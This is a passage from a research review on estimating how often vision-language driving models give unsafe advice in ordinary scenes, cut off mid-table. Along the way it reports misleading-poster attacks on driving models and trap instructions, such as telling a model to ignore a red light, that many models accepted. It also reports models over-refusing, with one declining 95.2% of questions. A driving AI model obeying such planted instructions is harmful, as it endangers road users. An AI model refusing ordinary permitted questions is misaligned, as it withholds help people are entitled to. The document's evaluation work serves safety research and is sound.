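A model can give bad advice because it overlooks an object, and the Clemson models missed some pedestrians and barriers in benign trials. A model can also recognise the hazard and still recommend the wrong action.

In *Drive-P2D*, Tang and colleagues also asked questions about objects and surroundings. GPT-4.1 identified the object that mattered most for the driving decision in 67.5% of cases and the state of a given object, such as the colour of a traffic light, in 73.7%. Both scores are well above its 57% for choosing the best action.

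Tang and colleagues calculated the correlations between scores on different tasks for the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and most were between −0.2 and 0.2. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. Even at 0.2, one score accounts for only 4% of the variation in the other (0.2² = 0.04). If bad decisions came mainly from bad perception, a model would tend to get both right or both wrong, and the correlations between those scores would tend to be stronger.

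The correlations fit a model that detects the pedestrian and still recommends driving on. They also fit a model that misses the pedestrian but gets the action right because it recommends slowing down by default. The difference matters for a base rate because only the first model would be counted as unsafe at the crosswalk.

The models' written explanations suggest that they make mistakes in both seeing and reasoning. Tang and colleagues had the models explain themselves before answering and sorted the errors into nine types. For both Qwen models, the most common type was faulty logic, such as a conclusion that contradicts traffic rules. The next two were overlooked cues, such as turn signals, and invented objects or details, in either order. Some correct answers came with wrong explanations.

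When asked which special conditions could affect the driver, a 38B version of InternVL sorted the options into groups such as lighting and weather, and mistakenly treated the question as requiring one choice from each group, even if none applied. If a model did this with hazards, it would warn about things that weren't there.

It is unclear whether the wrong actions were mostly dangerous or mostly over-cautious, but the results for high-risk scenes offer a clue. The large commercial models chose the best action more often in those scenes than in the whole set, while several small models did so less often:

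| Model | All scenes | High-risk scenes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.5% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.9% | 33.4% |
| Phi-4 (6B) | 44.6% | 26.4% |
| LLaVA-7B | 41.4% | 21.4% |

Tang and colleagues think that large models make better use of obvious dangers. Alternatively, large models may often recommend slowing down, which is more likely to be right in a dangerous scene. If so, many of their errors in ordinary scenes would be over-cautious. The small models' results are more troubling because their advice gets worse in dangerous scenes, where it matters most. Dolphins is about the same size as these small models.

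Larger models chose better actions, but how well they perceived a scene was still only weakly correlated with how well they chose. Qwen2.5-VL-72B chose the best action in 54.7% of cases, compared with 40.9% for the 7B version. Adding worked examples to the prompt helped some large models slightly but often made small models worse. The test used single photographs, so it doesn't show how long a wrong decision would last during a drive.

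### Invented details and generic advice

When a model answers in free text, it can make up details or give advice that has little to do with the road. In *Toward Automatic Safe Driving Instruction*, Sakajo, Takato and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of advice with videos from two dashcams, one facing the road and the other the driver. They tested the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-VL on 215 clips of about ten seconds each, before and after training them on 1,719 other clips.

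In one clip, a car rolls through an icy intersection at 8 mph. According to the reference answer, the driver should come to a complete stop at intersections and watch out for ice. Before training, the 3B model identified the snow and a stop sign but advised that the car "should follow the driver's instructions", which could mean accelerating, slowing down or changing lanes. The 7B model gave ten tips for driving in snow, including checking the tyres and keeping a full tank of fuel, but none was to stop at the intersection.

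Most of the ten tips are sensible, but a driver reading them all may miss the one action needed. Advice this general is also likely to stay the same from frame to frame as long as there is snow on the road.

After training, both models recognised that the car had rolled through the intersection, but they got other details wrong:

- The 3B model said that the road was dry. This is a dangerous mistake, because a car needs much more room to stop on ice.
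- The 7B model correctly described the ice but accused the driver of using aggressive language, which the reference description doesn't mention.
- Both models gave the speed as 10 mph. Sakajo and colleagues had used recorded speeds to write the reference answers, but they didn't give the speeds to the models. The training had apparently taught the models to state a speed whether or not they could tell what it was.

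The scores don't reflect how serious these mistakes are. Among other measures, Sakajo and colleagues used BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference text. The description that called the road dry scored 14.3, while the one that got the ice right scored 7.6. Across all the test clips, training raised the average BLEU score for driving advice from 1.7 to 11.8 for the 3B model and from 1.2 to 13.4 for the 7B model. The wording moved closer to the reference answers, but that is weak evidence that the advice became safer.

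The choice of training clips may also make a model over-cautious and needlessly critical. For each clip, an annotator had to choose one main event from ten categories, such as a crash, harsh braking or phone use, and no category covered uneventful driving. A model trained on these clips therefore has little opportunity to learn when not to correct the driver, and it could keep finding faults on an ordinary drive. Adding clips of good driving with no correction attached could help.

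Chang and colleagues included multiple-choice questions about objects that weren't in the picture, and most models handled these well when they could see the picture. But when the researchers tried out models for writing free descriptions of driving scenes, LLaVA-1.5-7B tended to repeat itself and make up details. A multiple-choice test may therefore understate how often a model would invent things when advising a driver in its own words.

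## How often do they recommend an inappropriate action on ordinary scenes?

In Fernandez and colleagues' Clemson comparison of three driving models, Dolphins recommended unsafe actions in 3.8% of benign frames, Omni-L in 5.1% and LeapVAD in 6.3%. These seem to be the only published base rates for VLMs that recommend driving actions, and they come from only two simulated scenes.

### The Clemson drives

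Both scenes are in Town04, a CARLA map with city streets and a highway. The models receive images from one forward-facing dashboard camera. The crosswalk scene has a bus shelter with an advertising panel on the left and a bus on the opposite side of the road. The highway scene has three lanes and a large billboard near the right lane. The shelter and billboard are there to hold a misleading poster in the attack trials.

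The comparison doesn't report how many benign drives it used to calculate its base rates. If Fernandez and colleagues used five drives per scene with 8 to 12 frames each, as in the transferability paper, each model answered for 80 to 120 frames. Dolphins would then have given about 3 to 5 unsafe answers, Omni-L 4 to 6 and LeapVAD 5 to 8. The best and worst models would be only two or three frames apart, so another set of drives could easily change the ranking.

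These counts are an inference, but a reasonable one, because the two papers share the simulator version, map, camera setup, scenes and models. However, the attack success rate for Dolphins at the crosswalk is 73.1% in one paper and 76.0% in the other, so the group probably didn't use the same drives for both. The number of highway frames is also doubtful. The recordings start 40 metres away, and a car at 85 km/h covers that in 1.7 seconds, too short for eight frames half a second apart.

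### Missed objects and unsafe advice

The group also checked how often the models mentioned the important object when they described a benign scene. They mentioned the pedestrian in 89.7% to 94.6% of the crosswalk frames and the barrier in 87.4% to 91.2% of the highway frames. The table turns these figures into misses and sets them beside the base rates:

| Model | Unsafe recommendation (both scenes) | Pedestrian not mentioned | Barrier not mentioned |
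|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 7.7% | 11.5% |
| Omni-L | 5.1% | 10.3% | 8.8% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 5.4% | 12.6% |

The models missed objects more often than they gave unsafe advice. If the two scenes contributed equal numbers of frames, Dolphins missed the important object in 9.6% of all frames. Its advice was unsafe in 3.8%, so at most 40% of its misses came with unsafe advice. That maximum is 53% for Omni-L and 70% for LeapVAD.

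When a model overlooks a barrier, its advice to "maintain speed" is often still correct. Overlooking a pedestrian is more serious, because a description of an empty road gives no obvious reason to recommend braking.

The numbers for Dolphins and Omni-L fit this explanation. With equal numbers of frames, the missed pedestrians make up 3.85% of all frames for Dolphins (half of 7.7%) and 5.15% for Omni-L (half of 10.3%), almost exactly their base rates. Perhaps these two models gave unsafe advice whenever they missed the pedestrian and at no other time.

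For LeapVAD, by contrast, missed pedestrians account for at most 2.7 percentage points of the 6.3% base rate. The rest must come from right turns on the highway, or from unsafe advice at the crosswalk in frames where it did mention the pedestrian. Its missed-barrier rate is 12.6%, and half of that is 6.3%, so missed barriers would account for the whole base rate.

All of this could be coincidence. The counts are small, and the group doesn't report whether the misses and the unsafe recommendations occurred in the same frames, which it could check from the answers it already has.

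A missing keyword also doesn't prove that the model failed to detect the object, since it may have detected the object but described it incorrectly. *Commit2Drive* (2026) measures this problem in ORION, a driving model with separate parts for perceiving the scene and answering questions about it. The average gap between the two parts' outputs was 0.4% on simple frames and 14.9% on complex frames, and when the two disagreed, the question-answering part was wrong in 94% of the scored cases.

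If the Clemson models are similar, some of their "missed" pedestrians were errors in the description. ORION's figures are also a reason not to assume that low error rates in two fairly simple scenes would hold on a crowded street.

### What the three base rates leave out

The group gives one base rate per model, not one per scene. If both scenes have the same number of frames, LeapVAD's 6.3% could mean 6.3% in each, 12.6% at the crosswalk and 0% on the highway, or the reverse. The remedy would depend on the split. A model that gives unsafe advice for one in eight pictures of a crossing pedestrian shouldn't advise anyone in a city, but it might still be usable on a highway.

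The 5.1% base rate is also not broken down by type of error. At the crosswalk, "accelerate" is worse than "maintain speed", and "maintain speed" is much less dangerous at 40 metres than at 10. All of the errors could have come early enough for a driver to correct, or none of them.

The Clemson scenes, which use a single front camera, also don't test for mistakes caused by hazards outside the front view, because the pedestrian and the barrier are both visible from the front. *WaymoQA* (Yu, Shin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a mistake. A model that receives only the front view concludes that changing lanes is possible and safer than slowing down, but the other cameras show a vehicle behind and to the right that makes the lane change impossible.

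The scenes are ordinary only in the sense that nobody has tampered with them. There is a pedestrian crossing the car's path in every crosswalk trial and a barrier beside the lane in every highway trial, because the group chose scenes in which a wrong answer would be dangerous. Most frames from a normal drive don't show a pedestrian crossing ahead. Suppose that 1% of them do, and that a model gives unsafe advice in 8% of those frames and in 0.1% of the others. Its base rate over the whole drive is then

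0.01 × 8% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.18%.

That is a small fraction of the Clemson figures, even though the model is just as bad at crosswalks. The base rate could also be higher than those figures on real roads, which have glare, rain, roadworks and unpredictable road users. Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that CARLA can't capture all of this complexity. They cite earlier research in which attacks developed in simulation also worked on physical systems, but that doesn't show that error rates without an attack would also be similar outside simulation.

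### Tests that provoke mistakes or select hard scenes

Other researchers report much higher failure rates for VLMs on driving questions. *Evaluation of Safety Cognition Capability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Gong et al., 2025) introduced SCD-Bench, which tests how models respond to misleading, malicious or unclear instructions. *AutoTrust* (Hua, Gao et al., 2024) tested six models, including Dolphins, on questions about street scenes, with and without attempts to mislead them. Yu and colleagues gave models and human experts four-option questions about rare and dangerous situations.

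The table shows some of the results next to the Clemson base rates:

| Test | Question or instruction | What counts as wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign trials, Fernandez and colleagues | What to do next | An action classed as unsafe in that scene | 3.8% to 6.3% |
| SCD-Bench, Zhang and colleagues | A misleading, malicious or unclear instruction | Accepting it | GPT-4o 16.6%, Qwen2-VL-2B 99.7% |
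| AutoTrust, plain questions, Hua and colleagues | Facts about objects in the scene | Any answer except the correct one | Dolphins 25.3% |
| AutoTrust, false statement first, Hua and colleagues | The same | The same | Dolphins 60.5% |
| WaymoQA, normal frames, Yu and colleagues | How to drive safely | Any option except the correct one | GPT-5.2 28.3%, experts 4.7% |
| WaymoQA, dangerous frames, Yu and colleagues | The same | The same | GPT-5.2 37.7%, experts 5.7% |

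(The AutoTrust rows are for questions from one of its source datasets, NuScenes-MQA.)

Only the first row contains base rates. Every instruction in SCD-Bench is a trap, such as telling the model to follow a white car when there isn't one, or to ignore a red light and accelerate. The 16.6% for GPT-4o is the share of traps that worked, so we can infer little from it about how often GPT-4o would recommend running a red light if nobody had suggested it.

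Acceptance rates also vary widely by type of trap. InternVL2-8B accepted 4.6% of the instructions that openly broke traffic rules, but 79.5% of the implicitly dangerous ones, such as "Increase your speed to 60 mph immediately." It accepted 99.4% of the instructions that referred to a missing or ambiguous object. A model's average therefore depends heavily on the mix of instruction types in the test. Zhang and colleagues weighted all six types equally, which is a fair way to build a test but doesn't reflect how often drivers give each type of instruction.

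AutoTrust shows the effect of provocation more directly because it includes the same questions with and without provocation. Hua and colleagues put a false statement before each question, such as a claim that only one traffic light was green when there were two. This raised the error rate for Dolphins from 25.3% to 60.5% on the NuScenes-MQA questions, but lowered it from 37.8% to 34.8% on another dataset, LingoQA. Telling the model to misbehave, for instance by ignoring the traffic light, raised the NuScenes-MQA error rate less, to 35.3%.

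Even the plain questions in AutoTrust don't give a base rate for inappropriate recommendations, because they are mostly about which objects are present, how many there are and what state they are in. Across all five datasets, Dolphins answered 48.9% of them wrongly, almost 13 times its base rate in the Clemson scenes. The two figures are compatible because a model that counts three parked cars instead of four may still be right to recommend "maintain speed".

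Questions about actions come closer to measuring unsafe recommendations, but as with *DriveAction*, a wrong answer isn't necessarily unsafe. In one WaymoQA example, the correct answer is that a lane change is possible but slowing down is safer. A model that rules out the lane change and recommends slowing down has misjudged the traffic, but its recommendation is still safe.

Accuracy can improve without any reduction in dangerous advice. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes 161 test questions on whether the car should proceed, slow down or stop. The right answer is "slow" for 124 of them, "stop" for 27 and "proceed" for 10. A program that always answers "slow" is right 77% of the time. Of its 37 errors, 27 are dangerous because the car should have stopped, and the other 10 are over-cautious.

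A second program receives only the number of relevant road users and gives the most common answer for that number. It is right 82% of the time, but it also misses all 27 stops. Both programs therefore give dangerously weak advice at the same rate, 16.8% (27 of 161), even though their accuracy differs by five points.

The choice of scenes also makes it hard to estimate a rate for ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues discarded images with fewer than two marked objects and gave priority to crowded ones. Yu and colleagues started from a Waymo collection of rare situations and kept the drives that matched one of 47 types of pre-crash situation defined by NHTSA, the US road safety agency. The dangerous moment takes up 2 to 4 seconds of a typical 22-second drive, or 9% to 18%, but Yu and colleagues chose the frames so that 60% of them show such a moment.

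The proportion of dangerous frames has a modest effect on GPT-5.2's error rate on planning questions. The rate would be about 34% if 60% of frames were dangerous, and 29% to 30% at the natural proportion of 9% to 18%. Adjusting to the natural proportion is still an incomplete correction, because even the "normal" frames come from drives that contain a hazard.

A model can do worse on ordinary scenes than on dangerous ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was wrong on 51.6% of the planning questions about normal frames and 36.0% of those about dangerous frames. A tendency to choose the cautious option could explain this, as with the large models in *Drive-P2D*.

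### Current models

No one seems to have published a base rate for any of the leading general-purpose models of 2026 or the driving models released that year, though researchers have tested some of them in other ways.

*DrivingBench* (2026) covers the parking-lot drives in which general-purpose models controlled a Toyota Corolla. The safety driver intervened only by braking, and there were no collisions in the reported trial. A count of his interventions would resemble a base rate, since each one presumably marks a moment when he didn't trust the model. But the car never reached 3 metres per second and there was no traffic, so we could infer little from the count about crosswalks or highways.

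*Language2Drive* (2026) reports how seven driving systems responded to six unsafe requests, such as to follow another car by less than one second. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 obeyed two of them, Impromptu-VLA obeyed one, and the other five obeyed none. However, only 11 of the 42 results met the benchmark's safety criterion. SimLingo, one of the five that obeyed none, never met it.

The test has no harmless versions of the requests, so it doesn't measure how often SimLingo drives unsafely when the passenger asks for nothing unusual. It's therefore unclear whether the requests caused the unsafe driving.

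*ReactBench-AD* (2026) pairs real driving scenes with edited versions that add hazards, and compares how models react to each. The original scenes would be a good source of benign frames, but the benchmark measures how the car moves, not what a model advises.

DiffusionDrive is a different kind of system, which plans a path for the car without giving any advice in words. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports that it has an unsafe time to collision in 4.9% of cases on unaltered recorded drives. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit something if everyone kept moving as they were. The 4.9% falls within the Clemson range of 3.8% to 6.3%, but the match is almost certainly accidental, because the figure measures the paths that a planner chose, under a different rule and on different roads.

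Anyone who measures a base rate for general-purpose models will also have to decide how to count refusals. Hua and colleagues told models that they could say "I don't know" if their training hadn't covered a situation, then showed them fog, snow, rain at night, traffic accidents and noisy images. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, declined to answer 95.2% of the questions, while Dolphins declined less than 0.1%.

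If a refusal counts as an appropriate answer, a model that declines this often can't have a base rate above 4.8%, however bad its advice is. If researchers leave refusals out, the rate rests on the few frames the model answered. Reporting refusals separately, as with over-caution, would be better.

Refusals may be common in practice. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026) warns that safety filters make some commercial models unsuitable for driving tests, regardless of their ability. In *DrivingBench*, whether the models refused to drive also depended on how the researchers framed the task.

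Models are poor at predicting when they will be wrong, so researchers can't rely on them to flag their own unsafe answers as a way to estimate a base rate without labelling every frame. When Hua and colleagues asked Dolphins whether it was sure, it kept a wrong answer in 33.6% of all cases, or about two thirds of its errors.

The same weakness appears in *BD-HazardVLM*, the test with pictures of roads in Bangladesh. Human annotators judged that 64.8% of the pictures could easily lead a model to describe things that weren't there. MiniCPM-V-4.6 flagged only three of the 500 pictures as having this risk, and the annotators disagreed with it on all three.

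### Human drivers

It is hard to say whether a base rate of 5% is high without a human comparison, and nobody appears to have asked human drivers the same question about the Clemson frames.

The human error rate might not be zero, since people may also reasonably answer "maintain speed" at 40 metres, which the group's list counts as inappropriate. A model with a base rate of 3.8% would be nearly as good as people if they gave such answers in 3% of the frames, but would look poor if they never did. A few volunteers could measure the human rate by answering all the benign frames in an afternoon.

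Other tests show how much human scores can vary. In *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?*, people answered 62.5% of basic questions about driving sequences correctly, only slightly more than the 57% for the best model, Qwen-VL-Max. The best human score was 65% when people saw the sequence as an animation, but 56% when they saw the frames side by side.

The experts in WaymoQA did far better, answering 95.3% of the planning questions on normal frames correctly. That figure may somewhat overstate how well people do, because Yu and colleagues had experts try the questions before release and revised those the experts found ambiguous or too difficult.

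WaymoQA may be the quickest way to compare current models with people, because it already has answers from both to the same planning questions. Someone would only have to sort the wrong options into dangerous and harmless ones. If a fifth of the wrong answers on normal frames were dangerous, GPT-5.2 would give an unsafe answer about 5.7% of the time and the experts about 0.9%. The true share could be very different, and it could differ between the model and the experts.

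## Which frames of a drive are put to the model?

The same answers from the same drive can give a base rate of 0% or 60%, depending on which frames the researchers count. They have to decide which frames to start and end with, how far apart the frames should be, and whether to show the model one frame at a time or several.

### The Clemson window

In the transferability paper, Fernandez and colleagues recorded each benign approach from 40 metres away until the car had passed, which they say gave 8 to 12 frames at half-second spacing. In the attack trials, the window opened when the misleading poster came into view, at about 30 metres in the crosswalk scene and 80 metres on the highway. At the stated speeds, and with the first frame taken at the start, those distances give the following numbers of frames:

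| Scene | Window opens at | Time to cover the distance | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk, 30 km/h, benign | 40 m | 4.8 s | 10 |
| Crosswalk, 30 km/h, attack | 30 m | 3.6 s | 8 |
| Highway, 85 km/h, benign | 40 m | 1.7 s | 4 |
| Highway, 85 km/h, attack | 80 m | 3.4 s | 7 |

Only the crosswalk numbers fall within the stated range. Even in that scene, an 11th or 12th frame would come after the car had reached the crosswalk. The pedestrian might then be out of view, and "maintain speed" might be good advice even though the group's list counts it as unsafe.

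On the highway, 12 frames half a second apart would cover about 130 metres of road. Neither Clemson paper explains the discrepancy. The group may have started the highway recordings further back, driven more slowly or spaced the frames more closely, or the range may apply only to the crosswalk.

The attack results also suggest that the highway frames didn't come from the stated window. In the comparison of the three models, Fernandez and colleagues report that LeapVAD's longest run of misled answers on the highway averaged 7.8 frames, which is impossible if a trial has only seven. They also say the attacks failed at 30 metres or more and at less than 5 metres. Only two of seven frames starting at 80 metres would fall between those limits, so the attack could succeed in at most 29% of frames, but the reported highway success rates are 75.6% to 81.7%. The remark about distance may apply only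 to the crosswalk, but the 7.8-frame average would still be hard to reconcile with a seven-frame window.

This affects the base rate because the formula pools all frames. With ten frames per crosswalk trial and four per highway trial, five trials of each would give 50 crosswalk frames and 20 highway frames, so the crosswalk would make up 71% of the total. A model that gave unsafe advice in 6% of crosswalk frames and 2% of highway frames would have a base rate of about 4.9%, compared with 4% if the scenes counted equally.

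If all three models answered the same number of frames, that number was probably 79, because 3, 4 and 5 unsafe answers out of 79 round to the reported 3.8%, 5.1% and 6.3%. No other total up to 120 fits all three percentages.

But LeapVAD mentioned the barrier in 87.4% of benign highway frames, and no whole number of frames out of a total below 87 rounds to that percentage. The researchers may have averaged the rates of separate trials or used different frames for the two measures, or the match with 79 may be a coincidence. A table with the number of frames in each trial would show which explanation is right.

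### Where the window opens and closes

Suppose that a model always answers "brake" on the way to the crosswalk except in three of the ten frames, where it answers "maintain speed". The frames are about 4.2 metres apart, at 40, 35.8, 31.7, 27.5, 23.3, 19.2, 15, 10.8, 6.7 and 2.5 metres. The labelling rule requires braking throughout. The table gives the base rate if the mistakes come in the last three frames, and if they come in the first three:

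| Frames counted | Mistakes in the last three | Mistakes in the first three |
|---|---|---|
| From 82 m to the crosswalk (20 frames) | 15% | 15% |
| From 40 m to the crosswalk (10 frames) | 30% | 30% |
| From 20 m to the crosswalk (5 frames) | 60% | 0% |
| From 40 m to 20 m (5 frames) | 0% | 60% |
| From 40 m, weighted by 1 ÷ distance | 69% | 9% |

(The first row assumes that the model makes no mistakes in the ten additional frames.)

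A long window can make a model look safer by adding easy frames. A short window close to the crosswalk leaves out early mistakes, which is reasonable if those mistakes are harmless. But the last few frames may come too late for the advice to matter. The car needs about 20 metres to stop with moderate braking, so a driver who followed the first "brake" at 40 metres would have stopped before the last three frames, which exist only because the recorded car kept going.

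Weighting by distance seems like a good compromise, because it counts every frame but gives more weight to closer ones. The simple version in the table gives too much to the closest frame, which is 2.5 metres away and gets 43% of the total weight. If the recording started two metres earlier, there would be an 11th frame about 33 centimetres from the crosswalk, and it would get 82%. Keeping the weight constant within the stopping distance would avoid this.

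Reporting the base rate separately for each distance would be better still, because readers could then choose their own window. Fernandez and colleagues reported attack success this way. The attack on Dolphins, for example, succeeded in 88.9% of frames at 15 metres. But they reported only one benign rate for Dolphins, so readers can't tell how often it gave unsafe advice at 15 metres without the poster.

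The benign and attack windows in the transferability paper also cover different stretches of road. At the crosswalk, the benign window includes the ten metres before the poster comes into view, where the pedestrian looks smallest. On the highway, the benign window covers only the second half of the attack window. The group could fix this by counting benign frames only from the distances it used in the attack trials and recording the benign highway drives from 80 metres.

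### How far apart the frames should be

The spacing between frames affects the rate less than the window does. Suppose a model would give unsafe advice on any frame from one 0.6-second stretch of the 4.8-second approach, or 12.5% of it. With a frame every half second, one or two of the ten frames fall in that stretch, so the rate is 10% or 20%. With five frames per second, it is 3 out of 24, or 12.5%. Closer spacing gives a finer measurement but doesn't change the rate on average. The extra frames also add less information than the same number of unrelated frames would, because neighbouring frames look so similar.

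An interval of half a second is plausible for a system that advises a driver, and it matches LeapVAD's two decisions per second, but it is slow for a system that drives the car itself. In *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026), a slow model processes the scene five times per second while a faster one acts 20 times per second. LMDrive, an older system in the same tests, calls its model on every other simulator step and repeats the previous command in between.

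*Dolphins* takes an average of 1.34 seconds per answer, so it can't keep up with a frame every half second. It could start on only four frames during the crosswalk approach, and the car would reach the crosswalk before the fourth answer was ready. A ten-frame trial produces ten answers only because the researchers can process a recording as slowly as they like. A base rate from such a trial describes the quality of the answers, but a driver would receive fewer of them, each based on an older frame.

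### One frame or several

Seeing several frames could help a model judge motion, but the Clemson papers do not make clear how many each model received per answer. According to the comparison, Omni-L processes each frame independently, while the cross-attention in Dolphins "maintains temporal context", which would require Dolphins to have received earlier frames in some form.

The most systematic test of the number and spacing of frames is VENUSS, the framework behind *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?*. The researchers tested more than 25 general-purpose models on over 2,600 driving scenarios. They arranged 1 to 10 frames in order in a single image, with 100 to 1,000 milliseconds between frames, and asked seven multiple-choice questions, such as whether the car was moving, accelerating or following another vehicle.

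Going from one frame to three or four improved the scores by 31.5%, but more frames brought no further gain. Spacing the frames further apart also helped, with average accuracy rising from 50.7% at 200 milliseconds to 59.2% at 1,000 milliseconds. The researchers think frames only 200 milliseconds apart are nearly duplicates, and that current models can't combine information from long sequences.

The second conclusion is doubtful because of how they varied the settings. When they changed the number of frames, they kept the spacing at 200 milliseconds, so four frames covered 0.6 seconds and ten covered only 1.8. When they changed the spacing, they kept four frames, so the span grew from 0.6 to 3 seconds. The models may have benefited mainly from seeing a longer stretch of the drive. Ten frames a second apart might have beaten four, but they didn't test that combination.

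Chang and colleagues found that, at one frame per second, their model predicted no better from ten seconds of past driving than from five. This supports limiting how much past driving the model is shown, though they tested only one model, on a different task. *RiskCueBench* (2026), a test of whether video models can recognise risks from early signs, likewise found only marginal improvements from a higher frame rate.

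In VENUSS, the best model scored 57% and the best person scored 65%, but these scores measure how well they understood a scene, not how safe their driving advice would be. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and none was trained specifically for driving.

For driver assistance that isn't safety-critical, VENUSS recommends four frames, 300 to 500 milliseconds apart. It considers this fast enough for two or three answers per second, but the models in its table averaged 1.6 to 7.1 seconds per query. Running queries in parallel could produce more answers per second, but each would still arrive late.

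Giving the model several frames at a time also shortens the stretch of road its answers cover. If it needs four frames half a second apart, its first answer can come only 1.5 seconds into the recording. The ten-frame crosswalk approach then yields seven answers, and a four-frame highway approach yields one. To get answers for the same stretch of road, researchers would have to start recording 12.5 metres earlier at the crosswalk and 35 metres earlier on the highway.

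The frames must also come from before the moment of the advice. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) meets this condition by giving its model only a short run of the most recent frames. *An interactive enhanced driving dataset for autonomous driving* (2026) gives models six frames spread evenly over a whole traffic interaction. Sakajo and colleagues used two frames per second, the same spacing as at Clemson, but their models were shown the full ten-second clip before commenting. Both of these methods are sensible for testing whether a model can explain what happened, but they would make the base rate of unsafe advice look too low, because a model that has been shown a pedestrian reaching the other side no longer has to predict it.

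### Other ways to choose frames

Researchers can use the Clemson window to estimate how often a model gives unsafe advice as the vehicle approaches one particular hazard. The group's earlier study of crash videos used every fifth frame, which is close enough to time a response to within a sixth of a second. But a rate of unsafe advice calculated from those videos would apply only to the moments before a crash.

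In *PhysPatch*, another attack study, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) took only the first frame from each of the 1,000 driving scenes in nuScenes, a widely used dataset. They removed images that already contained the object their attack was meant to make models report, which left 992 when that object was a stop sign. Each scene counts once, so long scenes have no more influence than short ones, and the sample covers far more places than two simulated roads. But the first frame may come long before anything happens, and a single frame can't show whether a mistake would last.

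For driving advice, this method would estimate how often a model is wrong at one moment in a typical nuScenes scene. Guo and colleagues report a rate of 0.0% on unaltered images for all 12 models they tested. That rate counts answers that match the attacker's target, and they had removed the images where such an answer would have been correct, so it isn't a base rate. Someone could turn the same images into a benign test by asking for the next driving action and having people label the answers.

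To estimate how often a model gives unsafe advice in everyday driving, researchers would need random moments from ordinary trips, and they would have to choose whether to sample by time or by distance. At two frames per second, a car that drives one kilometre at 50 km/h and then waits 30 seconds at a red light produces 144 frames while moving and 60 while standing. In one *RiskCueBench* example, Google's Gemini predicted a risk while vehicles were waiting at a red light. A model that did this throughout the wait, and nowhere else, would raise a false alarm in 29% of the frames. With one frame every seven metres instead, the wait would contribute a single frame and the rate would be about 0.7%.

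Random sampling is also an inefficient way to study rare hazards. If a pedestrian is crossing ahead in 1% of frames, researchers need about 5,000 random frames to get 50 with a crossing pedestrian, the number that five Clemson crosswalk trials provide. They could instead record many approaches to each hazard, measure the rate of unsafe advice for each hazard, and weight the results by how often the hazards occur on ordinary trips. They would then need random frames only to estimate how common each hazard is, which takes much less labelling than judging the model's advice on every frame.

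## How precise is a rate counted over frames of the same drive?

A hundred frames from ten drives contain less information than a hundred frames from a hundred drives. Neighbouring frames look similar, so a model that misses a pedestrian in one is more likely than usual to miss them in the next. The measured rate of unsafe recommendations is therefore less precise than it would be with the same number of independent frames.

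*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values in language models, uses the term pseudoreplication for ignoring this problem and pooling repeated measurements of one thing as if they came from different things.

### The design effect

The design effect is the factor by which correlation within a trial inflates the variance of a rate. With m frames per trial and a correlation of ρ between any two of them, it is

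design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The formula comes from adding up the frames of a trial, with 1 for an unsafe recommendation and 0 for any other. If each frame has variance σ², the variance of the total is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ² each:

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Without correlation, the variance would be mσ², so the bracket is the factor by which correlation inflates it. For ten frames per drive and ρ = 0.5, that factor is 5.5. A hundred frames, ten from each of ten drives, therefore give about as much precision as 100 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 18 independent frames.

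A correlation of 0.5 is large. If a model gives unsafe advice in 4% of all frames and we learn that it did so in one frame of a drive, the chance that it does so in any other frame of that drive rises from 4% to 52% (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.96).

The Clemson group hasn't published a value of ρ for its drives, but tests of language models give an idea of what is plausible. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined tests with related questions, such as several questions about the same text. He compared the usual standard error, which measures the typical size of the random error in a score, with one that allows for the grouping. The design effect is the square of their ratio, and from it we can work out roughly what ρ must have been:

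| Test | Questions per group | Ratio of standard errors | Design effect | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H (reading) | 3.3 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| MGSM (maths in several languages) | 10 | 1.88 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| DROP (reading) | 16.4 | 3.05 | 9.3 | 0.5 |

(The last two columns are calculations from Miller's figures and treat all groups in a test as equally large.)

Successive frames of one crosswalk seem at least as similar to each other as ten translations of one maths problem, so a ρ between 0.3 and 0.5 is a reasonable guess for the Clemson drives.

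The formula also assumes that the frames at 40 and 36 metres are no more alike than those at 40 and 3 metres, which is unlikely. If the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring frames and halves with every further step, the design effect for ten frames is only 2.6. The design effect depends on the average correlation over all pairs of frames, which is about 0.18 in this case.

### Intervals for the Clemson rates

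Fernandez and colleagues report the three base rates without any measure of uncertainty. As an illustration, two scenes with five trials each and ten frames per trial would give 100 frames per model. The rates of 3.8%, 5.1% and 6.3% would then correspond to about 4, 5 and 6 unsafe recommendations.

The usual 95% confidence interval is the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Over many repetitions of a study, intervals calculated this way should contain the true rate 95% of the time. For 4 errors in 100 frames, the interval runs from 0.2% to 7.8%. With only 18 effective frames, it would run from −5% to 13%, although a negative error rate is impossible.

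Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested this method on simulated results. With 100 independent questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for small samples of independent questions. Miller recommends the usual interval for tests with a large number of questions, which the Clemson studies don't have.

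The Wilson interval contains every true rate that would be compatible with the measured one. For a measured rate p, n frames and z = 1.96, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n).

To allow for correlation, we can replace n with the effective number of frames. This gives the following approximate intervals:

| Model | Unsafe frames in 100 | 95% interval, independent frames | 95% interval, ρ = 0.5 |
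|---|---|---|---|
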